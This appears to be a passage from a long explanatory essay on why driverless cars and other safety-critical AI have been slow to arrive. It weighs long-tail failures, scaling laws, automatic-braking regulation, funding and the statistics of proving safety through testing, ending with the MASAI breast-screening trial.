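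A crash in June 2022 shows how a wrong prediction can make a safe manoeuvre dangerous. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, describes it in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. A Cruise robotaxi had chosen a workable path for a left turn. Halfway through, its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to turn. The robotaxi braked in the middle of the junction, and the oncoming car hit it, injuring people in both cars.

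Poor sensing causes other failures. In experiments reported in Koopman's slides, blur, haze and poor focus made a network worse at recognising what was in an image. His team also found that an early system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training images included neither rain nor roadworks. Even correct sensor readings don't always prevent a crash. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus that its lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, had correctly detected. The software had rejected the lidar reading and estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus.

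Repairs can also create new faults. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on iterative improvement, argues that once engineers have fixed the simple problems, the remaining ones come from interactions among several parts. A system with 100 parts has about 1.2 billion groups of six, so nobody can check them all after each change. A neural network has no cleanly separate parts. When training adjusts the network's numbers to improve its response to one scene, those changes also affect its response to others.

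For this reason, Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update may invalidate earlier driving experience. Cities also change, adding new buses, scooters and road layouts. Sometimes the repair fails, as when extra training did not stop Waymo's cars from mishandling school buses. Koopman speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network handles everything from camera images to steering. Any of these problems would make progress slower than in the table, where every fix was assumed to be permanent.

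### Do larger models shorten the tail?

More data and computing could move a developer along the same curve faster, or they could improve generalisation so that one lesson covers many kinds of surprise. Only better generalisation shortens the tail. Koopman defines an edge case as something under-represented in the training data, so the tail depends partly on the model, and one that generalises well will meet fewer surprises on the same street.

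Research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing, mostly supports the case for faster improvement. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo on 447,000 hours of human driving to predict the movements of road users and plan the car's path. As computing increased, prediction error fell along a power law, and so did failures in simulated driving. A failure meant causing a collision or making much more or much less progress than the human driver had.

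Those failures were levelling off above zero. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that limited data and simplified inputs caused this floor, and they caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing to establish a law for driving performance. Their data also covered 5.6 million miles, a distance in which average American drivers would have about ten crashes. The result is encouraging for moderately difficult traffic but is weak evidence about events that happen once in ten million miles.

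At NVIDIA, the chipmaker, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, got a more discouraging result with a deliberately simple system. They measured how far its predicted position three seconds ahead was from where the human driver actually went. After training on 8,192 hours of driving, they estimated the extra data needed for further gains:

| Reduction in prediction error | Additional driving data needed |
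|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |

In a simulator, the car's performance stopped improving after only 256 hours of training data, when it could drive about a kilometre before leaving the road. Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to training it to imitate human drivers. A small error puts the car somewhere a human driver would never have been, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover.

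The table shows how much more data it takes to improve a system when the developer changes nothing else. It doesn't measure a limit on driverless cars, since commercial robotaxis are far better than it would suggest, and a larger network matched the original's accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192.

Better choices of data and training task reduce that expense by getting more from each hour of driving. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) argues that a model gains more from extra data when it learns to predict how the scene will develop as well as to copy the driver's actions. However, neither result shows how much rarer the rarest failures become.

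The hope for a shorter tail rests on foundation models, large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) says that driving models trained on millions of hours responded suitably to construction zones, emergency vehicles and unusual pedestrians, though nobody had explicitly programmed those responses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody explicitly programs any response in a trained network, and millions of hours of driving include many construction zones. Good performance in situations absent from the training data would be stronger evidence.

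Olson expects such performance because people already manage it. A 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons can reason through an unfamiliar situation, and a car that understood how people behave would need far less data. In October 2025, Karpathy doubted that language models generalise in this way "out of the box". General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, so his doubt carries less weight now, but a robotaxi must also reason correctly within a fraction of a second.

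### What new cities reveal

The speed at which Waymo now opens in new cities is the best evidence that some of the tail has shortened. Waymo took years to expand from one Phoenix suburb to the whole metropolitan area and San Francisco, according to Electrek's *Waymo announces expansion*. In November 2025 it announced driverless operation in five new cities, beginning with Miami. The other four, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, had public riders by 24 February 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026).

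The time between the start of driverless operation in a city and the point when anyone there can hail a car has also fallen. It was about eight months in Dallas and about ten in San Antonio, but only about three in San Diego and Tampa, where driverless operation began in the summer of 2026. Part of the difference may reflect how many cars were available rather than how well they could drive.

Waymo says in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that the local peculiarities it has to train for are "becoming fewer with every city". It has an interest in saying so, but its launch dates support the claim. The tenth city took less time than the second, which would be unlikely if every city had its own long tail of rare situations. Much of what the cars learned in Phoenix and San Francisco evidently works in Texas and Florida.

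Unfamiliar conditions still take special preparation. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo trained its newest system for winter in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York before launching in Denver. A lack of local rules can also cause delays. Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) notes that some cities go from mapping to paid rides in months, while those without robotaxi rules take much longer.

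A quick launch mainly tests features that a fleet meets in its first few weeks, such as odd junctions and local driving habits. It cannot test for events that happen once in ten million miles, because a new city's fleet takes a long time to drive that far. A larger fleet also meets rare events more often. Waymo's cars covered 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At Koopman's illustrative rate of one unsafe surprise per million miles, they would have met about 33, while a fleet driving 300,000 miles would probably have met none.

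## How much of the delay comes from rules, money and bargaining?

The long tail is an engineering explanation for the delay. A rival explanation is that the technology was ready, or nearly ready, and that regulators, lawyers and accountants held it up. Chopra's 2017 forecast was of this kind. Automatic emergency braking is a good test of this idea because it is much simpler than a robotaxi, nearly every new American car has some version of it, and carmakers and their regulator have publicly argued for three years about what it can do.

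### A deadline that keeps moving

In May 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires every new car and light truck to brake by itself for a vehicle ahead at speeds from 6 to 90 miles per hour, and for a pedestrian at 6 to 45. On the test track the car must not touch the target. The vehicle tests go up to 62 miles per hour, but above 50 they assume that the driver has also braked, but not hard enough. The pedestrian tests take place in darkness as well as daylight because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

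NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year, or roughly $22 per new vehicle. Most of that is for software, since NHTSA expected only 5% of vehicles to need an extra radar.

The earlier standard was voluntary and far weaker. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to fit automatic braking to nearly all their vehicles, and the last of them met the final target this year. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, reports that a system could qualify by cutting the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 miles per hour, so a car in the faster test could hit the target at 15 miles per hour and still pass.

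NHTSA first proposed giving carmakers three years to comply, and four for some of the night tests. It settled on five years, until September 2029, because it thought the technology needed time to mature. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, told the insurance magazine Carrier Management that carmakers could comply "far sooner".

The carmakers thought they could not comply. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider, and NHTSA refused the main requests in November 2024. The Alliance sued in January 2025 and called the rule "practically impossible with available technology", as Shepardson reported for Reuters. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court paused the case that February so that the new administration could review the rule. In March 2026 the government told the court that it was preparing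 to give carmakers two more years.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA published a proposal that would move the deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to September 2031. The 2029 date remains the legal one until the agency completes the change. In NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown that cars still had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

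Safety groups objected the same day. The National Consumers League (2026) condemned the delay, and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called it unnecessary because 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since some of those systems may do no better than the 2016 pledge required. The group also found it odd that the same government department was hurrying driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking, onto the road. But a robotaxi can carry lidar and other sensors that would be too expensive for a family hatchback.

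### Missed pedestrians and false braking

The carmakers' main technical argument is that a car that never hits the dummy will sometimes brake hard unnecessarily. This is partly because of the distance a car needs to stop, which is v²/2a for a car at speed v that slows at a constant rate a. At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so the brakes must be fully on at least that long before the predicted impact. The table assumes hard braking on a dry road, at 0.9 times the acceleration of gravity.

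| Speed | Stopping distance | Latest moment for full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7 metres | 0.6 seconds before impact |
| 45 mph | 23 metres | 1.1 seconds before impact |
| 62 mph | 44 metres | 1.6 seconds before impact |

A walking adult covers about a metre and a half in 1.1 seconds. A person that far from the car's path may be about to step into it or stop at the kerb, and the two can look the same to a camera. At 25 miles per hour, the car can wait half a second longer to see which happens.

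The software therefore has to act on a probability. It estimates the chance p that a collision is coming and brakes when p passes some threshold. If missing a pedestrian is m times as bad as braking for nothing, braking does less expected harm whenever

p × m > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + m).

With m = 100, the car should brake whenever the chance of a collision is above about 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 braking events would be unnecessary, and few drivers would put up with that. If engineers raise the threshold to keep drivers happy, the car will fail to brake for more people.

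Uber made a choice of this kind with its test cars, one of which killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before emergency braking so that it would not react to false alarms. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving, and the employee behind the wheel was not watching the road.

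False braking is dangerous too. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* describes a federal investigation into drivers' complaints that Freightliner trucks braked for no apparent reason.

Even a very low rate of false braking could cause many injuries across a whole country. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. If stricter software caused one extra false stop per million miles, and one in a thousand of those stops injured somebody, the result would be 3,000 injuries a year, about an eighth of the number NHTSA expects the rule to prevent. Both rates are invented for illustration. At one extra false stop per 100,000 miles, the rule would cause more injuries than it prevented.

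Nobody has published the real rate of false braking. In its November 2024 reply to the carmakers, NHTSA admitted that it had too little data to calculate it, so it estimated the rule's benefits by assuming that the rate will not change. The rule includes two tests for false braking, but NHTSA concedes that they are not comprehensive. It planned to deal with cases the tests miss through recalls.

The trade-off is fixed only for a given set of sensors and network. A second sensor that can confirm a doubtful detection, or a network that better predicts where people are heading, reduces both kinds of mistake. NHTSA believes that well-designed systems would not brake falsely, which seems optimistic. The carmakers assumed in their petition that a more sensitive system would make more false stops. They offered a simulation of how a false stop affects the car behind, but no evidence of how often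 false stops would happen.

### Is the rule practically impossible?

Track tests give some support to both sides. In NHTSA's 2023 research, the best car avoided every target except in the test behind a braking vehicle, where it touched the vehicle in three of five runs, at about 3 miles per hour or less. That car cost less than the market average, and its maker had not designed it to meet the rule. A different car passed all its runs in that test. So for each test, at least one car on sale in 2023 could pass, but no car passed every run of every test.

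The difference matters because NHTSA allows one attempt at each test. Suppose a car avoids the target 99% of the time and faces 20 separate tests. Its chance of passing them all is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%,

so nearly one such car in five would fail somewhere. The carmakers asked for a rule under which five successes in seven attempts would count as a pass, and then the same car would fail fewer than once in a thousand times. But a car that hit the dummy in one run out of ten would also have a 97% chance of passing any given test. The carmakers are right that a single attempt forces them to build in a large margin. NHTSA is right that their alternative would let through cars that regularly hit people.

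Front crash prevention improved quickly once IIHS made its test harder. IIHS introduced a tougher vehicle-to-vehicle test in 2024, and only three of the first ten small SUVs did well. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the next 30 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings. According to IIHS, more than 77% of the 2026 models tested so far have done so. Sensors and computing didn't improve that much in a year, so many carmakers had evidently been building to the level that the pledge and older ratings rewarded.

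Performance in the dark has improved more slowly. In the first IIHS night test in 2022, four of 23 vehicles earned the top rating and more than half earned the lowest rating or none (Carrier Management, 2022). IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* reports that some of the worst did not slow at all before hitting the dummy. Even in the second-best group, no car traveling at 37 miles per hour avoided a pedestrian walking along the road at night.

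The motoring organisation AAA ran its own night tests, with a dummy crossing in front of cars at 25 miles per hour. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the cars avoided the dummy in none of the runs in 2019 and in 60% in 2025. They still had difficulty with the high-visibility clothing that roadside workers wear, a weakness that Koopman's team had found in an early system years before. The improvement is impressive, but 25 miles per hour is a modest speed and the rule requires success every time.

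NHTSA's claim of slow progress and the insurers' claim of fast progress can both be true, because IIHS's ratings largely reflect speeds up to about 43 miles per hour, whereas NHTSA is worried about higher speeds and darkness. NHTSA's announcement gives no pass rates for the 2025 models, so outsiders can't judge how far short they fall.

The carmakers are best placed to know whether the rule is possible, but they also have to pay for it, so their claim deserves some discount. Still, cost alone doesn't explain their resistance well if the real figure is anywhere near $22 a car. They have more to fear from recalls. A carmaker could fail the federal test if its system doesn't brake readily enough, or face a recall for false braking if it brakes too readily. The rule also forbids a switch whose only purpose is to turn the system off, so annoyed drivers could not disable it that way. The Alliance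 complained that handling false braking through recalls would be unfair.

It could have strengthened that complaint with data from cars already on the road. Carmakers have the best access to such data, but they also have legal reasons not to publish their own faults. NHTSA is now asking for false-braking data again, and the response should be more informative than either side's arguments so far.

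NHTSA is not a neutral judge of feasibility either, since it defended the rule as practicable under one president and proposed to delay it under the next. The law lets the agency require technology that carmakers have not yet perfected, and it used that power in 2024. Moving the deadline after the industry sued may lead carmakers to expect that they can negotiate the next one too.

NHTSA might have saved more lives by compromising on the contact limits. Toyota and Volkswagen asked it to allow contact at up to 6 miles per hour, a rule the best car of 2023 would have passed. NHTSA refused after calculating that the change would lead to one more pedestrian death and 2,192 more minor injuries a year. The proposed delay could lead to about 720 more deaths if each year's new cars would otherwise have saved 362 lives, although many cars will improve before the deadline anyway. Looser contact limits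 would have been better if they had secured the 2029 date, but they might not have, because the carmakers also objected to the test speeds.

"Practically impossible" therefore overstates the problem. Carmakers could have built much better braking earlier, and weak incentives explain why many didn't. But nobody has yet shown that a whole range of ordinary cars can pass every test, in the dark and at high speed, without more false braking. The two-year delay looks partly technical and partly negotiated, but the published evidence doesn't show exactly how much of it was due to each.

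### Places with few rules

If regulation were the main cause of the delay, driverless services should have arrived much sooner in places with little of it. Arizona comes close to a natural experiment, because its governor told state agencies in August 2015 to support self-driving tests, and the state didn't require a special permit as California did. Waymo was running cars around the Phoenix suburbs with nobody in the driver's seat by the autumn of 2017.

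Waymo did not open driverless rides to the public until October 2020, although Arizona had not blocked it during the three years before that. Even after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, the governor suspended only Uber's tests.

Texas is a second case. A 2017 law let companies run vehicles there without a driver and stopped cities from adding their own rules, but Aurora's first driverless freight run came almost eight years later.

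| Place and service | State opened its roads | First public or commercial driverless service | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, robotaxis | August 2015 | Waymo, October 2020 | 5 years 2 months |
| Texas, freight trucks | September 2017 | Aurora, spring 2025 | about 7 years 8 months |
| California, robotaxis | April 2018, with permits | Cruise, June 2022 | 4 years 2 months |

California had the strictest rules of the three and the shortest wait. That does not mean permits shorten the wait, since developers had tested cars in California for years before the state let them remove the driver, and Cruise started later, when the technology was better. Companies chose the Phoenix suburbs for their wide roads and sunshine as well as the state's permissive governor. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that the cars were ready and only paperwork was missing.

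Waiting for permits caused some of the delay. Waymo applied in December 2022 for permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, and California's utilities commission granted it in August 2023. That eight-month wait mattered to a business that was losing money, but it was short compared with the forecasts' error, which was a matter of years.

Federal rules did more to hold back cars built without a steering wheel or pedals. American safety standards were written for cars with human drivers, so GM needed an exemption for the Origin, a robotaxi with neither. GM applied in February 2022. NHTSA had still not decided in July 2024, when GM shelved the vehicle and blamed regulatory uncertainty as well as cost. Waymo avoided the problem by using cars with steering wheels.

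### Slower approval in Europe

Tesla's supervised driving system is a clearer example of how regulation can delay a release. It is a level 2 system, so a driver must watch the road at all times. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard required Tesla to get the software approved before releasing it. Tesla offered it to any buyer in North America from November 2022. In Europe, an authority has to approve such a system before drivers can use it, and the Netherlands became the first EU country to approve Tesla's in April 2026.

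Other countries have followed, including Denmark, Belgium, Lithuania and Estonia, and Italy has given tentative approval, according to The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The six countries named here have about a fifth of the EU's population. Officials did not vote at their two previous meetings, and the next is on 15 December.

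Some of the resistance concerns what Tesla has chosen to let the car do. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. Tesla could presumably make that change in software without any advance in AI.

European approval therefore accounts for most of the more than three years that Dutch drivers waited for the software after American drivers got it. Whether the wait left Europeans worse off depends on how safe the system was in 2022. European regulators can't be the reason the system still needs a human supervisor, because American owners have had it all along and still have to watch the road.

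The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI passed in 2024, is even less likely to have delayed these systems. It sets duties on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for a list of uses that includes hiring and road traffic management, and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Because the duties have not yet started, they cannot have kept a product off the market, though the prospect of them may have discouraged some investment. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to them directly.

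The postponement happened because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to demonstrate compliance were not ready. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025, but they missed that date, much as aviation's committees did with their own standard for machine learning. Some of the delay came from ordinary committee work, since dozens of national delegations have to agree on a text. But someone also had to specify how to test for the "appropriate" accuracy and robustness the law requires, so regulators and engineers were waiting for each other.

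### When the money runs out

Three well-funded projects closed between 2022 and 2024. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off. Apple cancelled its car project in February 2024 after about ten years without showing a vehicle to the public. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, having spent more than $10 billion. Cruise had lost its California permits after a crash in October 2023, but GM attributed its decision to the time and money needed to expand and to growing competition.

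A late technology can become a bad investment even if everyone still expects it to work. Take an imaginary robotaxi business that will be worth $20 billion on the day it launches and costs $2 billion a year until then, with investors who want a 15% annual return. If the launch is three years away, the project is worth

20/1.15³ − 2 × (1/1.15 + 1/1.15² + 1/1.15³) ≈ $8.6 billion today.

If the launch is eight years away, the same calculation gives a loss of about $2.4 billion. A sensible board would now close the project, even though only the date has changed. Farley's and GM's explanations both fit this pattern. In both cases, slow engineering came first and the loss of funding followed.

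The closures probably caused some delay themselves. Developers keep most of their driving data private, so when Argo closed, its rivals did not automatically get its data on the rare situations its engineers had found and fixed. Fewer companies also meant fewer test fleets. But this is unlikely to have added many years, because Waymo had Alphabet's money throughout and still took until 2020 to open a small driverless service. Apple could have afforded to continue for decades, yet according to press reports from the last months of its car project, it had already reduced its goal from a driverless car to one with driver assistance and had still delayed the launch to 2028.

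## How much testing would prove a system safe enough?

A developer with enough money could keep its cars on test roads until their record showed that they were safe. Working out how long that would take is mostly arithmetic.

Suppose there is a probability p of a death in any one mile that a car drives. Its chance of driving N miles without a death is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

When pN equals 3, that chance is about 5%. So a fleet that has driven N miles without a death either has a death rate below 3/N per mile or has had luck with at most about a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call 3/N the 95% upper limit on the rate. The same rule works for flight hours, scans or anything else that can be counted.

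Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to show that it was no worse, a fleet would need to drive

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If one person dies along the way, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

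Cars that are safer than human drivers can fail this test. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a one in twenty chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe has about a one in five chance. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

Showing that cars are better than human drivers takes much more driving, because the difference has to stand out from the random variation in the number of deaths. The distance grows with the inverse square of the difference. For a fleet with 20% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock calculated 5 billion miles for an even chance of detecting the improvement and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the improvement is only 5%, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are more common, so they need less driving:

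| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is no worse than human drivers, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| It is 20% better than human drivers (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

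Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety through test driving alone. In a mailing-list discussion with Koopman and others in December 2025, the software engineer Derek Jones objected to the assumption of a fleet of 100 cars, which would need 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. He called that calculation "just silly". A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would need 14 years.

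Jones is right about fleets already in service. Waymo's cars alone had driven about 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. But Kalra and Paddock asked what anyone could know before release, and someone has to decide that driverless cars are safe enough before 100,000 of them are on the road.

The human death rate is also a difficult benchmark because it changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, then rose to 1.37 in 2021, according to *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024). Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to choose a baseline that makes their systems look safer, for example by comparing their systems' driving in easy conditions with a human average that includes dangerous ones.

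### Three billion hours

For the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, the same rule gives

3 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours,

or about 340,000 years for one unit. The imaginary fleet of a thousand airliners, flying three million hours a year between them, would need a thousand years.

Two papers from 1993 explained why engineers could not get round this. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* examined conventional flight software at NASA. It used a stricter target as its example, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would fail on average once in 1.14 million years, so even 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

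They then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target once engineers had removed 23 bugs. But the last of those would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the equivalent wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

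The second shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. When the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can easily miss this problem in a more reliable system. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

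Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. This could help with equipment that acts only in emergencies, but not with flight controls, which take in ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how much an observer should believe after a successful test. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

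t ÷ (t + s).

So after a system has run for a thousand hours without failure, the odds are even that it will last another thousand. Even odds of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours but wants even odds of a million more must, in effect, have had that much confidence in the system before the test began.

A development method's past success provides limited reassurance about the next system. If a company's method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next system an 11 in 12 chance of success. The remaining 8% chance of failure is far above 10⁻⁹. They also cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

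They claimed that nobody could know in advance that a complex program had met the 10⁻⁹ target, and that "no solution exists, at present". They did not think the target was foolish or impossible to meet. One option was to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow engineers to assume that safety software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, and a test of that size is practical.

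### What engineers know before the test

An observer with no prior opinion is unrealistic, since nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about how it was built. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much this prior knowledge could shorten a road test.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a curve showing how probable the engineer considers each possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify the whole curve, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the parts they made up. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is a hundred times safer than human drivers". Many curves fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test.

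When there are no deaths, the worst curve is easy to describe. The engineer's 10% of doubt all goes on a car that is only just too dangerous, because that car is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The number of miles needed for 95% confidence is then

n = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] ÷ (p − ε),

where θ is the engineer's initial confidence, p is the death rate to rule out and ε is the much lower rate the engineer believes in. The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. The table uses the human death rate for p and a hundredth of it for ε.

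| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer | Death-free miles needed to show it is no worse than human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula. At 90% confidence, the method needs only a quarter of RAND's distance. The last row shows that an engineer who is already 95% sure has nothing left to prove, so the method depends on the initial confidence being justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulation or from a separate safety system simple enough for conventional checks. But before a car has driven on a public road, 90% confidence that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a very strong belief.

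A death also does far more damage under this method. By the same theorem, one death raises the 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while RAND's figure rises only from 275 to 435 million. The reason is that "at least a hundred times safer" includes cars that are almost perfect. A death would be nearly impossible in such a car, so the conservative calculation treats it as strong evidence that the engineer was wrong. (This assumes that the best possible car would have one death per 10¹⁵ miles.)

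The quality of the failure records also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) considered a monitor that decides whether to intervene or let a car carry on. Its log might record four failures, but not which were missed dangers and which were false alarms. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who tries to be cautious by assuming the worst can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

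### New software and new cities

All these calculations, except the bug-fixing trend, assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, so that past miles are representative of future ones. But developers keep changing the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the software version used to drive them.

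Under that rule, frequent updates would leave very little evidence about each version. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 2.6 million a week. If the software changed every week, a week without a death would show only that the current version had fewer than about 117 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly a hundred times the human rate.

Most updates change only part of a car's behaviour, so discarding all the miles driven before an update would waste evidence. But counting them all would be rash because, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do.

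Zhao and colleagues calculated how much evidence could carry over. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence. Its developer then releases a new version or moves to a new city. The further death-free miles needed depend on how sure an assessor is that the change has not made the car more dangerous:

| Confidence that the new version or city is no worse | Further death-free miles |
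|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt that the new version is no worse than the old one means 19 million miles of driving. With 20% doubt, the new version needs more than twice as much driving as the old one, even though the old one's record counts in its favour. This apparent paradox arises because the assessment of the old version started from a 90% belief in its design, while that of the new one starts only from the weaker belief that it is probably no worse.

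At 80% confidence, once the old version has driven beyond a certain number of miles, every extra mile it drives increases the number the new version must drive. The longer record raises the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one is not, which the old miles cannot rule out.

Changes in the weather raise the same problem even when the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city, with difficult situations falling from 14% to 9% of the total. Assuming 90% confidence that summer was no worse, a thousand winter situations without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving helped less and less. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that old evidence is worth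 much less than the same amount of new evidence, even when conditions get easier.

In the mailing-list discussion, Strigini agreed with Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume that the car doesn't change. He still thought the simple calculation was useful, because it shows what a driving record could prove in the best case. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even in that case, it doesn't need a more complicated analysis to know that the claim is too strong.

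### A trial with enough failures

Breast screening shows what direct testing can do when failures are more common. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, according to Lund University, a model gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

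The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93.

The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with a rate up to 18% higher with AI, which is just within the 20% margin the researchers had set for calling the AI method "non-inferior". News reports by ecancer and others described the result as a 12% reduction in later cancers, but that overstates it, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

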